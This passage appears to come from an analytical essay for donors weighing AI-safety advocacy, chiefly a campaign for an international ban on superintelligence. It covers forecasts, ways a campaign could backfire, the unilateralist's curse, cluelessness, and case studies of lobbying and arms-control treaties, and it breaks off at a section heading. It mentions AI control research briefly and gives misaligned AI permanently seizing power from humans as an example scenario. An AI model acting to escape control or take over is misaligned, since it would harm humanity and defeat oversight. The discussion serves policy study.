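The ranking changes at about 6.7 years, in 2033. RAND (2025), in a report with the Centre for Future Generations, considered 2030 to 2040 a plausible period for the arrival of AI that matches people at most economically useful cognitive work. A donor who accepts that range can't tell which project is better without estimating how likely such AI is to arrive in each part of it.

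Forecasts also change quickly. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that, in about three months, Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 for when an AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than its AI coding tools. A donor with a deadline seven and a half years away would switch from the institute to the campaign after a revision of that size.

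Using only the median can also give the wrong ranking. Kokotajlo gave a 28% chance that transformative AI would arrive in the current presidential term, 35% for the next term, 13% for the one after and 24% for later. If the deadlines in those four periods are about 1, 4, 8 and 20 years away, the campaign adds 1.9 points on average and the institute adds 2.8. The institute has the higher average even though it would probably open too late, because it does much more if there is time. The campaign is the better choice only for someone fairly sure the deadline is close. Amodei was in that position in early 2025, when he expected AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" almost certainly by 2030.

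Ord used similar reasoning about writing a book, which takes about five years to have much effect. He estimated a 1 in 5 chance that transformative AI would arrive before then, so the book kept 80% of the value it would otherwise have had. He thinks people working on AI risk probably undervalue slow projects, though he notes that work done now may count for more because few others are doing it.

The further away the deadline is, the more it matters whether a project's effects last. Guerreschi's coalition is concentrating on President Trump, whose term ends in January 2029. If the coalition raised h by a tenth until then and had no effect afterwards, it would add 0.9 points with a deadline two years away, as much as a campaign with lasting influence. With a deadline twelve years away, it would add only 0.5 points, while the lasting campaign would add 3.2.

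## Could the project make things worse?

A campaign can waste its budget, but it can also do harm. It may lower the chance of an agreement, for example by provoking an industry to fight harder, or it may lead to an agreement that leaves the world worse off.

Suppose a campaign has a 30% chance of raising the probability of a treaty by 4 percentage points, a 20% chance of lowering it by 5, and otherwise no effect. Its marginal impact is 0.3 × 4 − 0.2 × 5, or 0.2 points. If the chance of backfire is 25% instead, the marginal impact is −0.05 points. The impact becomes negative when the chance of backfire exceeds 24%, and nobody can estimate the chance of a political backfire precisely enough to tell 20% from 25%. A donor can still look at how campaigns backfire, because a campaign can avoid some of the causes.

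### Warnings that attract competitors

One reader of ControlAI's plan argued that warnings about AI led directly to the founding of OpenAI and Anthropic. Elon Musk's early emails show that he worried about extinction, and he responded by helping to start a company that builds AI. The reader expects governments to react the same way once they understand that AI could be a superweapon, because the job of politicians is to get power.

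A ControlAI author replied that the founders mostly kept doing what they already did. Sam Altman was an entrepreneur, so he started a company, and Dario Amodei was an AI researcher, so he researched AI. The author also argued that governments spread decisions across many people, which should favour caution if those people understand the danger, and that an uncontrollable superintelligence would give its builder no power. The critic answered that if people keep doing what they already do, politicians will use AI to seek power.

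The two companies are weak evidence of what warnings do overall. Google already owned the AI company DeepMind when OpenAI began in 2015, so a race might have started anyway, perhaps later.

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes an older case. In 1939, the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that uranium could sustain an explosive chain reaction. He kept quiet until war broke out, then told colleagues because he feared a German bomb. This set off Britain's own bomb project. He later decided that he had overestimated the German threat.

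Unlike the weapon Rotblat worried about, the system ControlAI warns of would not obey its owner. But a minister could believe ControlAI's claims about the power of superintelligence, doubt its claims about losing control, and so might want their own country to build it first. ControlAI could check whether its briefings have this effect by asking lawmakers, before and after a briefing, whether their country should try to build superintelligence first.

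Another reader accepted that awareness could backfire but thought the possible gain was very large and the damage would be limited, because many powerful people already know about AI. In the example above, cutting the chance of backfire from 20% to 5% would raise the marginal impact from 0.2 to 0.95 points. This reply works if politicians already know that AI is powerful but don't know that it could kill everyone. ControlAI's experience with lawmakers supports the claim that they don't know this. If lawmakers have also given little thought to AI as a weapon, most of the damage may not have happened yet.

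A third reader thought the plan "well worth a shot", partly because politics has worked reasonably well for limiting atomic weapons. The critic's side replied that politics also worked very well for creating them. They added that "worth a shot" suits bets with a lot to gain and little to lose, which doesn't describe a campaign that might start an arms race.

One of ControlAI's authors rejected this way of deciding. This author thinks everyone will almost certainly die without a global ban, and has only ever seen one plan for a robust ban, which requires mass awareness. If a ban really has no chance without awareness, a campaign can't lower that chance. But it could still bring the catastrophe forward by some years. It could also reduce humanity's chance of surviving without a ban, which someone less pessimistic might put at 30%.

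### Opposition, polarisation and weak agreements

A campaign can also provoke opponents who would otherwise have stayed quiet. Super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on American elections, entered the 2026 midterms with money from OpenAI and the investment firm a16z. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) reports that these groups aimed to block state AI rules and punish the lawmakers who pushed them.

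Alex Bores, who had written an AI regulation bill in the New York State Assembly, ran for Congress in 2026. Of the $50.7 million that the two main networks of AI super PACs, Public First and Leading the Future, put into that year's primaries, $21.3 million went towards helping or defeating him, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), citing The Intercept. He lost in June. Other legislators may now be more reluctant to sponsor such a bill.

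Industry opposition can backfire too. Bores said that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI". *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reported that by late October, AI super PACs were changing tactics, facing a bipartisan backlash. Most of the Republicans they backed then lost, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). A president's party usually does badly in midterms, so these losses don't show that voters were punishing the industry. Super PACs on both sides of the debate over regulation also spent money, according to *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* (Chenoweth, 2026).

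A donor should count only the opposition that her project adds. ControlAI expects to add little because the industry already lobbies heavily. That is plausible while a campaign is still briefing legislators, but less so once its bill is close to passing, when companies have the most to lose.

It is less clear whether AI is becoming a partisan issue. In September 2026, TechRadar's *SuperPACs are funneling millions of dollars into pro-AI candidates* called it one of the most divisive issues in American politics, after President Trump said that communities that reject data centres would end up "backwards and poor". But a bipartisan backlash suggests that the division doesn't follow party lines. If it did, a treaty would be much harder to ratify, because ratification requires a two-thirds vote in the US Senate. A campaign that won over every senator in one party could still leave the treaty further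 from ratification if it lost support in the other.

ControlAI tries to avoid this by talking only about extinction. Some American groups instead oppose data centres as a way to slow AI down. This may win them allies faster, but it ties their cause to a dispute in which the president has already taken a side.

A weak agreement can also reduce the political will for a strong one. Suppose a strong treaty is worth 100, a weak one 10 and no treaty 0, and the strong treaty has a 20% chance of being adopted if nobody signs the weak one. Securing the weak treaty for certain is then worthwhile only if the chance of later replacing it with the strong one stays above about 11%.

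A weak agreement could also raise the chance of coordinated AI governance, because people can learn from it how to run a stronger one. Lifland expects Anthropic's 14-day waiting period to gain only a little time, but still sees value in practising the technique. A donor judging a weak agreement can check whether it provides for training inspectors or sets a date for further talks.

### When the most optimistic group acts

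Many groups can leak a document or publish an alarming report without anyone's permission. If several of them consider the same step, the most optimistic group will act, even if the rest are right to hold back. Bostrom and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse.

In their model, each group estimates the value of a step with a random error drawn from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. If the true value is −1, the step does harm, but each group has a 16% chance of judging it worthwhile. The chance that at least one group does so is about 50% with four groups and 82% with ten, even though every group wants the common good and none is biased towards acting. The model assumes that the groups err independently, so these chances would be lower if the groups relied on the same evidence.

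For example, ten organisations might learn of confidential talks between American and Chinese officials. Even if nine keep quiet because they expect publicity to wreck the talks, the tenth can still make them public.

The same arithmetic applies when each party can block a step, so the curse can block good agreements as well as lead to bad campaigns. If a treaty with a true value of +1 needs four governments to ratify it, and each has a 16% chance of misjudging it as harmful, there is about a 50% chance that at least one will refuse.

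A group can correct for the curse without consulting anyone. Experienced auction bidders know that the winner is often the person who most overestimated the prize, so they bid less than their own estimate. Similarly, a group can estimate a step's value by assuming that every other group has judged it less favourably. If the true values of possible steps also follow a bell curve, centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1, then each of four groups should act only if its estimate is above 1. Groups that can talk to one another can pool their evidence or vote.

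Bostrom and colleagues consider the objection that this would have silenced Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War, since most people with access to the papers would presumably have voted against him. They answer that successful rebels may be easier to remember. They also accept that where people defer too much to authority, the curse may do some good by offsetting that deference. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* defends unilateral action more generally, and notes that people tend to invoke the curse when they want to stop somebody else.

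If ControlAI is right that many AI experts voice their worst fears only in private, those experts may be too deferential in this way, and a group that waits for its peers' approval before speaking plainly would add to the silence. The case for waiting is stronger for irreversible steps, such as exposing secret talks, and hardly applies to lobbying for a bill, because a legislature still has to agree.

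### Would more coordination be good?

If a world with an international ban is worse than a world without one, a campaign for the ban does harm by succeeding.

The strongest argument for a halt or a long slowdown is that nobody knows how to make superintelligence safe, or will know soon. Lifland doubts that, even with AI speeding up their work, researchers are only a year or two from being highly confident that they can align it, meaning make it reliably pursue the goals its developers intend. Making the risk very small would therefore take many years of slower progress. America's lead over China is much shorter than that, so the United States can't slow down for that long alone without losing its lead. If negotiations failed and China was determined to race, Lifland would have American companies resume development, but as slowly as they could without losing, while the United States looked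 for ways to slow China down.

Opponents of a halt worry about what would be lost and who would enforce it. Amodei expects great benefits from AI and believes that companies can build it safely, though he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Roughly 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year. If superintelligence would prevent all of those deaths from the day it arrived, a year's delay would mean as many expected deaths as a 0.75% risk of extinction, counting only people alive today. A twenty-year halt would have to cut that risk by 15 percentage points to be worthwhile. Someone who puts the risk at 5% would reject that halt, while someone who puts it at 50% might accept it. The assumption that superintelligence would prevent all deaths is extremely optimistic, and counting future generations would make delay look much better.

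A ban could also concentrate power. Governments would need to monitor the world's advanced computing, and under proposals like Tolga Bilge's, a single international laboratory would train all the most advanced AI systems. If an official or a faction took control of that laboratory, no rival could match it. The critic who fears an arms race thinks that only a strong public movement can prevent such abuses, and that lobbying governments without one would give them even more power.

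Another reader asked what would happen if the winning coalition included people hostile to technology in general, who went on to ban other things. ControlAI agreed that this could happen and would be bad, but considered it better than extinction. It leaves open whether people should eventually build superintelligence under better institutions.

Opponents also fear that only one side would keep an agreement. If American companies stopped and Chinese ones continued in secret, China could build superintelligence first, with no more safety than before. This objection is strong when nobody can check compliance, but reliable inspections would weaken it.

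A third group would slow AI mainly through domestic law. Amodei proposes that governments require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside companies with roughly the access of an employee, impose waiting periods, and have the power to block dangerous models. The United States can require all of this by law without China's consent. According to *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei argues that the United States has a large enough lead to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to hold China back. He supports three bills for that purpose. Limited agreements, such as the US-China channel for handling AI incidents, could accompany such laws without either country giving up the technology.

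Mowshowitz agrees with much of this programme but thinks Amodei is too confident in it, asserting with little argument that good practice and moderate caution can make the risks very small. Lifland objects that Amodei hardly mentions international coordination, as if a domestic slowdown could be enough.

Much of this dispute is about how many years of slower progress safety requires. If the American lead is two years, domestic law could be enough for a two-year slowdown. But if safety requires ten years, the United States would fall behind long before it was ready, and only an agreement that binds China would help.

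A donor who is unsure whether a ban would be good can weigh the possibilities by their probability. If she thinks there is a 60% chance that a ban would be 50 units better than no ban, and a 40% chance that it would be 40 units worse, each percentage point that a campaign adds to the chance of a ban is worth 0.14 units. It would be worth 0.5 units if she were sure of the 50-unit gain.

### When nobody can tell

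But the donor may have no good reason to choose 60% rather than 40%, and at 40% each point would be worth −0.04 units. The philosopher Hilary Greaves discusses this kind of problem in *Cluelessness* (2016).

Greaves begins with a harmless case. Helping an old lady across the road delays other people by a few seconds, which changes who meets whom and which children they conceive. One of those children might become a dictator. These distant effects probably don't in fact cancel out, and may well be larger than the good of helping her. But it is equally plausible that not helping her would lead to a dictator, so the distant effects come to zero in expectation, and helping her is still the better choice.

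Complex cluelessness is different, because there are real reasons on both sides and no clear way to weigh them. Greaves's example is a charity that gives out bednets against malaria. Saving children's lives affects the size of the population, and there are serious arguments both that a larger population is good and that it is bad. The effects on everyone else could be larger than the benefit to the children. These arguments aren't symmetrical, so a donor can't assume that they balance.

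A ban on superintelligence looks like the same kind of case. It might prevent extinction or entrench a dictatorship, and the two possibilities are supported by very different evidence.

A sceptic can reply that the donor should settle on the probability that seems best to her and act on it. Greaves allows that this may be right, but explores another view, on which the donor should hold a range of probabilities when her evidence doesn't favour one. If her range for the ban being good runs from 40% to 60%, the campaign is worth funding at one end and harmful at the other. A permissive rule allows any choice that no alternative beats across the whole range, so she may fund the campaign or refuse. A strict rule forbids any choice that an alternative beats anywhere in the range, so she may do neither, although she has to do one of them.

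DiGiovanni (2025) argues in *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness* that people imagine the future only in broad categories, such as "misaligned AI takes over", and have never thought of some possibilities. The possibilities they have thought of may be a biased sample, because people who like to act will notice reasons for acting. DiGiovanni would call one option better than another only if its expected value is higher under every reasonable way of filling in the details.

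DiGiovanni's example is research on AI control, which tries to keep AI systems from doing harm even if they have bad goals. He supposes that this research could lower the chance of AI permanently taking power from humans by as much as 2 percentage points if it works as intended, or raise it by as much as 1 point if it makes companies complacent. He says he made up these figures, and he argues that nobody can justify a narrower range.

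DiGiovanni also separates doubt about whether an intervention will have its intended effect from doubt about whether that effect is good. A campaign for a ban faces both. He concludes that concern for everyone who will ever exist gives no reason to prefer one strategy to another.

Greaves herself is less pessimistic about work on AI risk. In a passage that DiGiovanni quotes, she and the philosopher William MacAskill argue that no reasonable range of probabilities would include one on which such work saves only 0.001 lives per $100. DiGiovanni thinks they badly underestimate how often such work could backfire. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* also criticises Greaves, arguing that her distinction between simple and complex cases fails and that the problem is worse than she believes.

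The most practical reply, in *A case for ignoring unawareness*, is that if DiGiovanni is right, there is no good reason to choose any action over another, so people lose nothing by assuming he is wrong. DiGiovanni answers that people have other reasons for acting, such as compassion and the duty to avoid dishonesty. If he is right, those reasons should decide what they do. A donor who would otherwise fund a misleading but effective campaign would then have to refuse.

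*The Train to Arbitraryland* points out that it is unclear when a problem becomes too poorly understood for a best guess. DiGiovanni accepts best guesses about local matters, but many decisions fall somewhere between choosing a gift and shaping the whole future. Under his rule, the most extreme reasonable view can also block a choice that every other view supports.

A donor can make the problem easier by asking a narrower question. If she wants to know whether a campaign will lower the risk of a catastrophe for people now alive, she doesn't have to estimate the value of civilisations in the distant future. She still has to judge whether the campaign will provoke an arms race, but she can look for evidence of that by watching how governments respond over the next few years.

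## What do earlier campaigns and treaties show about the influence of one actor?

In 2009 and 2010, companies spent more than $700 million lobbying on the Waxman-Markey bill, an American climate bill. That was about 14% of all recorded lobbying spending in those years. The bill would have capped the country's greenhouse gas emissions and let companies trade permits to emit. It passed the House of Representatives in the summer of 2009, but Democrats withdrew it from the Senate a year later, when it was a few votes short. While Congress considered the bill, people could bet on whether it would become law. Two economists, Kyle Meng and Ashwin Rode, used those bets to estimate how much the lobbying had changed its chances.

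### Lobbying on one bill

Meng and Rode measured how the share price of each company that lobbied moved when the betting odds on the bill changed. If a company's shares fell whenever the bill looked more likely to pass, investors expected the bill to hurt it. The researchers could therefore identify likely winners and losers without relying on what the companies said, as they explained to Gabbatiss (2019) in *Lobbying against key US climate regulation ‘cost society $60bn’, study finds*. They then compared each company's expected gain or loss with its spending, using a model in which companies lobby for their own benefit.

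According to Meng, in *Political lobbying and climate policy*, company lobbying as a whole lowered the Waxman–Markey bill's chances by 13 percentage points. *Waxman–Markey Lobbying Spending and Change in Firm Value*, from EPIC, an energy institute at the University of Chicago, puts the bill's chances at 55% without the lobbying and 42% with it. Companies that expected to gain from the bill outspent those that expected to lose, but had less influence.

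The 13 points come from a model, because nobody could observe how the bill would have fared without lobbying. The estimate also depends on the betting odds having been reasonable. Meng lists other common explanations for the bill's failure, including Senator Ted Kennedy's death, which cost the Democrats their filibuster-proof majority, and President Obama's decision to put health care first.

The estimate is also a net effect. Since the winners were pushing for the bill, the losers must have lowered its chances by more than 13 points. A campaign for limits on AI should therefore expect the companies that would lose most to be its most effective opponents. Gabbatiss reports that, in the model, giving more free permits to companies that lobbied against the bill would have reduced their opposition and made the bill more likely to pass. A project that found terms AI companies could tolerate might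 achieve more than one that tried to outspend them.

Outspending them would be hard in any case. Leippold, Sautner and Yu (2026), in *Corporate Climate Lobbying*, found that listed American companies each spend an average of $267,000 a year lobbying against climate policy and $195,000 lobbying for it.

### Ninety-eight issues

*Lobbying and Policy Change* (Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues, 2009) followed 98 randomly chosen American policy issues for four years, so its results don't depend on one bill that may be unusual. Policy stayed the same on 58 issues (about 60%), changed modestly on 13 and changed significantly on 27. Resources such as money and staff explained less than 5% of the difference between success and failure.

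Resources predicted so little partly because a well-funded campaign tends to attract well-funded opponents. Only 19 of the 98 issues had a large imbalance in resources. The side seeking change had the advantage in 12 of these and won a change in five of them. The side defending existing policy had the advantage in the other seven and prevented a change in six.

Even a campaign with no organised opponents can fail. *Does Money Buy Power* (Leech, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2007) describes an attempt to abolish a 3% tax on phone bills that dated from the Spanish-American War. Nearly 100 groups supported abolition, no organised group opposed it, and only two members of the House voted against it. But Senate leaders had other priorities, and by the next session the budget surplus had gone. *Assessing business advantage in Washington lobbying* (2015) found that, among unopposed advocates, businesses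 were much more likely than others to get what they wanted. ControlAI expects little organised resistance but isn't a business, so it may not have this advantage.

Baumgartner and colleagues also estimated how much a side's chances depended on its resources relative to its opponents'. For a side seeking change, moving from the 20th to the 80th percentile of relative resources was associated with a rise from 17% to 32% in the chance of success within two years. After four years, the relationship was not significant. The president mattered more. The chance of change within two years was 24% when the administration wasn't defending existing policy and 6% when it was.

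These figures are correlations. Donors may give to causes already likely to win, and presidents may avoid fights they expect to lose. Still, the figures suggest that President Trump's opposition to global AI rules is a bigger obstacle than any shortage of campaign money. This supports Guerreschi's decision to focus on people close to Trump, but it doesn't show that Guerreschi's coalition can reach them.

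### An experiment on access

A randomised experiment avoids the problem of donors backing likely winners. Kalla and Broockman, in *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*, worked with CREDO Action, a liberal group campaigning for a bill to ban a chemical. In the summer of 2013, CREDO emailed 191 congressional offices to request meetings with about a dozen of its local members, all of whom had donated to political campaigns. The emails to a randomly chosen third of the offices called these members donors, and the rest called them constituents.

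A member of Congress or chief of staff was available in eight of the 64 offices that knew about the donations (12.5%) and three of the 127 others (2.4%). The first rate is about five times the second, but both counts are small. The donor label led to meetings with more senior people but not to more meetings overall, since about half the offices in each group agreed to one.

Nine legislators sponsored the bill during the experiment, in equal proportions from the two groups, and Congress never voted on it. Kalla and Broockman therefore conclude that their results provide little evidence about whether donations change legislation. In a later experiment, *Do political donors have greater access to government officials*, Jenkins, Landgrave and Martinez tested how city governments in five American states complied with requests for public records, and did not find even an effect on access. The two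 results are compatible, because answering a records request doesn't take up a senator's time.

ControlAI has already met hundreds of lawmakers, so access is probably not its main difficulty. Its argument for a ban depends on what happens after the meetings, and the experiment could not measure that.

### Securing Soviet weapons

Historians can sometimes trace one actor's role from a meeting to a law. In November 1991 the Soviet Union was breaking up, with about 27,000 nuclear weapons on its territory. Senator Sam Nunn and Representative Les Aspin proposed using American defence money to help secure them. They withdrew their amendment, which also included humanitarian aid, because Congress was hostile to foreign aid and the White House gave little support.

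Six days later, David Hamburg, president of the Carnegie Corporation, a grant-making foundation, brought Nunn and Senator Richard Lugar together with Ashton Carter of Harvard, who had led a foundation-funded study of what could happen to the Soviet arsenal. Carter briefed the two senators, stayed to help their staff draft a bill, and repeated the briefing to 16 senators at breakfast two days later. Within about a week, the Senate approved $500 million by 86 votes to 8. By 2009 the resulting programme had dismantled or eliminated 7,514 warheads, according to *Nunn-Lugar Report* (Soskis, 2013).

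The first amendment serves as a rough control, because it failed only days before a similar one succeeded. But other things changed in between besides the briefing. Lugar's support made the proposal bipartisan, and the new version emphasized weapons much more. Soviet officials and researchers also came to Washington and asked for help, and one historian thinks they did more than anyone else to convey the urgency. Nunn had been worried since a visit to Moscow that summer, and his staff were already working on a similar plan.

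Soskis concludes that Nunn might have got a similar bill through without the study, but almost certainly not as quickly. The foundations therefore probably brought the law forward. Even a few months could have mattered a great deal, because Congress was about to adjourn for the year and the Soviet Union ceased to exist in December.

They had also prepared for years. Carnegie began a programme to prevent nuclear war in 1983, and Carnegie Corporation (2012) describes grants for arms control, links between American and Soviet experts, and research institutions. The MacArthur Foundation gave the Brookings Institution $5 million in 1989 for related work. The cost of the 1991 study alone therefore greatly understates the cost of the influence.

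### Scientists across the Iron Curtain

The Pugwash conferences, which began in 1957, brought together scientists from both sides of the Cold War to discuss nuclear weapons informally. Joseph Rotblat, one of the founders, was a physicist who had helped start Britain's own bomb project because he feared a German bomb. He and Pugwash shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize.

Karnofsky (2019), in *History of Philanthropy Literature Review*, finds a fairly strong case that the Pugwash conferences influenced the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests except those underground, and the 1972 treaty that limited defences against ballistic missiles. People closely involved in both negotiations credited the conferences. Yet the American branch of Pugwash estimated that it needed only $50,000 for 1963, or roughly $410,000 in 2019 money, and in most years it ran on about half that. If Pugwash made even a small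 difference to either treaty, it was very good value for money. Karnofsky doubts that such opportunities are still common, because far more philanthropic money is now available for them.

Pressure for the test ban also came from public fear of radioactive fallout and from the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, which had frightened both governments. Norman Cousins, a magazine editor, carried messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev. *The role of Norman Cousins and Track II diplomacy in the breakthrough* (Pietrobon, 2016) examines his part in the treaty. Different accounts can therefore credit different private intermediaries with the same event.

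Historians also lack much of the evidence needed to separate these influences. Kraft, Nehring and Sachse (2018) point out in *The Pugwash Conferences and the Global Cold War* that many of the relevant documents remain classified and that influence through informal conversations is hard to assess. They think Pugwash arguably changed the climate of opinion around policy and may have influenced policy directly.

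*The Pugwash Conferences and the Anti-Ballistic Missile*, a case study of the 1972 treaty, traces how the idea that missile defences could worsen an arms race passed from American scientists to their Soviet colleagues. The researcher suggests that the scientists' discussions, if they had any effect, made Soviet negotiators willing to propose extensive limits, but does not think the discussions were necessary for the final outcome. Christiansen and Simonen (2025), who wrote a book on Pugwash, describe the organisation's impact on world politics as "modest". By contrast, a 1972 Soviet report on Pugwash's first 15 years credited the organisation's proposals with six agreements.

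### A ban without the great powers, and a plan that failed

Six organisations founded the International Campaign to Ban Landmines in 1992. UN talks on mines, which worked by consensus, produced only tighter restrictions in 1996. That October, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, surprised other governments by inviting them to return to Ottawa by the end of 1997 to sign a complete ban. In December 1997, 122 states signed.

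The campaign against landmines changed how people saw the weapon, and without it Canada would have had far fewer willing partners for a treaty. The Red Cross also campaigned for a ban, and Princess Diana's visit to an Angolan minefield drew worldwide attention. But campaigners could not open a treaty for signature themselves. Without a government prepared to leave the consensus talks, the result would probably have been the tighter restrictions agreed in 1996.

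The United States, Russia and China never joined the landmine treaty. It could still do a lot of good, because every signatory that stopped laying mines made its own territory safer. But a ban on superintelligence that left out the United States and China would miss most of the leading developers. Countries can also reverse their commitments, as Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states did in 2025 when they decided to leave the landmine treaty because they feared Russia.

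The Baruch Plan of 1946 had a much more powerful backer. The United States, the only country with atomic bombs, proposed that an international authority control all dangerous nuclear activities. Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the plan to the United Nations, had added a rule that no country could veto the punishment of violators. The Soviet Union wanted the United States to destroy its bombs first, but the United States wanted working controls in place before it did so. The UN commission approved the plan in December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not go ahead without Soviet consent.

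Baruch's rule gave Moscow an easy reason to refuse the plan, but most historians of the Soviet programme think Stalin would have wanted his own bomb under any version of it. His scientists were already working on one and tested it in 1949. If the historians are right, a better negotiator would have made almost no difference to the chance of controlling nuclear weapons.

### The 99–1 vote

In May 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years. On 1 July the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the ban. Common Sense Media, Encode and Americans for Responsible Innovation had campaigned against the ban and welcomed the vote as a victory. Many others had also campaigned against it, including 40 state attorneys general, 17 Republican governors, children's groups, musicians and Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon.

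A single group could have mattered despite the 99 votes against the ban, because the count exaggerates how one-sided the struggle was. Two days before the vote, Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee had agreed with Senator Ted Cruz, the ban's main supporter, on a shorter ban of five years with exceptions. She abandoned the deal on 30 June and moved to strike the ban altogether. Once the ban was clearly going to lose, even Cruz voted to remove it. A group that helped change Blackburn's mind may therefore have had a large effect, though persuading a senator in the final hours probably made no difference.

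Blackburn explained her decision by saying that states should be able to protect their citizens until Congress had passed laws on children's online safety and privacy. This suggests that children's groups influenced her more than organisations that had mainly warned about catastrophic risks. It is weak evidence, though, because politicians tend to give the reasons that voters will like best.

The winners were also defending existing policy, which is easier in Washington than changing it, so their success is weak evidence that the same groups could secure a new law, let alone a treaty. The fight also continued after their win. In December 2025 President Trump used an executive order to direct the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

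### Studying only the successes

People write histories of the Nunn-Lugar programme because it worked. Anyone who studied only successes would find that energetic experts and generous foundations nearly always preceded them, and could easily conclude that the experts and foundations were the cause. To check that conclusion, they would need to know how often the same efforts preceded failures.

Steven Teles and Mark Schmitt compare two American campaigns in a 2011 article in the Stanford Social Innovation Review. Advocates of health care reform spent hundreds of millions of dollars, built coalitions and worked out the technical details in advance, and their law passed in 2010. Advocates of the climate bill did much the same for more than a decade, with help from a former vice president and an Oscar-winning film, but their bill failed that same year. Someone who studied only the health campaign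 would have recommended methods that had just failed in the climate campaign.

Selection can also hide influence. In the Sunlight Foundation's *Who has a say in Washington* (2014), a researcher who compiled historians' accounts of American policy changes admits that they cover only changes that happened. Business more often wants to prevent a change, so the method misses those successes and understates its influence. Historians would likewise find little evidence of an AI company quietly keeping a proposal off the agenda.

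Choosing issues at random, as Baumgartner and colleagues did, largely removes this bias. There have been too few attempts at treaties on dangerous technologies to do the same with them. The next best approach is to include known failures, such as the Baruch Plan, and ask which conditions were present in each success but missing from the failures.

### Judging a campaign without a control group

When there is no second case to compare, an evaluator can use process tracing. She breaks a claim of influence into steps, works out what evidence each step should have left, and does the same for rival explanations. The most useful evidence is likely if the claim is true and unlikely if it is false.

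If Carter's briefing won over the Senate, senators who disliked the first amendment must have heard it or learned of it from colleagues. Evidence that they did neither would nearly refute the claim that the briefing changed their minds, though confirming that they knew of it proves little. Memoirs by the participants also support the claim, and Nunn and Lugar called the reversal the most abrupt they had known. But participants enjoy telling such stories. Carter himself, in a book with William Perry, recalled that some senators at the breakfast offered their support not only because of the danger, and that Nunn swore him to secrecy about the bargaining.

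Suppose an evaluator starts out 50% confident that the briefing was decisive. She thinks flattering memoirs are 90% likely if it was and 60% likely if it wasn't, so finding them should raise her confidence only to 60%. Now suppose she looks instead for a private note from that week in which a senator says the briefing changed his vote. Such a note might have a 20% chance of turning up if the briefing was decisive and a 2% chance if it wasn't. Finding one would raise her confidence from 50% to 91%, while failing to find one would lower it only to 45%.

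Process tracing can also separate the claim that the study persuaded senators to act from the claim that it supplied the contents of the law. The second claim is weaker, because many of the law's provisions were already in the failed amendment.

An AI campaign could make this kind of evaluation much easier by recording what each lawmaker thought before a briefing and what other events might change their mind. Without such records, evaluators who start years later have to rely on memory.

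Teles and Schmitt doubt that anyone can reliably judge the effect of a single campaign, because the causes of political outcomes are too tangled and luck matters too much. In Firetail's *A shield not a sword*, an interview about their article, Teles compares advocacy to Russian roulette with 20,000 chambers, where the bullet is the advocates' preparation. It matters if an opportunity comes, but usually none does. He thinks people nearly always read too much into a political success.

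They advise judging an organisation over many years, by whether it notices opportunities, understands its opponents and changes tactics when conditions change. A funder should also judge all its grants together, since it can't know beforehand which will matter. An organisation that trains people who later succeed elsewhere also deserves some credit for their success.

Counting wins over a longer period doesn't remove the role of luck. Suppose a skilled group has a 20% chance of winning each major campaign and an average group has a 10% chance. After ten campaigns, the skilled group has an 89% chance of at least one win, but the average group has a 65% chance, so a single win in ten campaigns hardly distinguishes them. That is why Teles and Schmitt rely on an experienced evaluator's judgement of how an organisation works. But an evaluator who knows which groups won may see skill in whatever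 they did. Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Assessing Advocacy* proposes a more structured method, which scores campaigns on nine conditions, such as favourable timing and effective champions. If evaluators recorded the scores before the campaigns ended, a funder could later check whether they predicted the results.

### How large an effect is plausible?

The figures from American lobbying can be compared with ControlAI's estimate using odds. For Waxman-Markey, the change is from the bill's chance with the lobbying to its chance without it.

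| What changes | Change in probability | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| Removing all company lobbying on Waxman-Markey | 42% to 55% | 1.7 |
| A side seeking change goes from the 20th to the 80th percentile in relative resources | 17% to 32% | 2.3 |
| ControlAI gets $50 million a year, if the chance of a ban is otherwise 9% | 9% to 10% | 1.1 |
| The same, if the chance is otherwise 5% | 5% to 10% | 2.1 |
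| The same, if the chance is otherwise 1% | 1% to 10% | 11 |

The first two rows describe the combined efforts of many organisations. The median issue in a larger survey by Baumgartner and Leech involved 15 interest groups, so a side might have about eight. If eight equal groups together multiplied the odds by 2.3, each would multiply them by about 1.11, which is close to a push of 0.1 in log-odds. That would raise a 10% chance by about 1 percentage point. This is a rough estimate of what one capable group can do in ordinary conditions, and it may be too high because the 2.3 comes from a correlation.

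ControlAI's 10% fits that guide if the chance of a ban is already about 9%. If the chance is 5%, the extra money would have to move the odds about as much as a whole coalition's resources usually do. If it is 1%, the money would have to move the odds far more than either of the first two rows suggests is normal.

One actor can sometimes have a much larger effect than the guide suggests. If the Nunn-Lugar bill had a 20% chance of passing that year without Carter's briefing and a 60% chance with it, the briefing multiplied the odds by six. Nobody knows the true figures, but an effect of tens of percentage points is believable because the danger was obvious, two respected senators wanted to act, and their colleagues needed a reason to change their minds within days. The vote also committed only the United States, and only to spending money. At the other extreme, Baruch had the backing of the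 most powerful country in the world and may have had no effect, because the other side had already decided.

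## Did a resignation and an essay move AI companies towards a slowdown in September 2026?

Within five days in September 2026, a researcher resigned from Anthropic with a public warning, Anthropic's chief executive called for slower AI development, and leaders of three competing companies agreed with him. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) noted that the agreement came after the resignation. Whether the resignation caused the agreement depends on what those leaders would otherwise have said and done.

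### Five days in September

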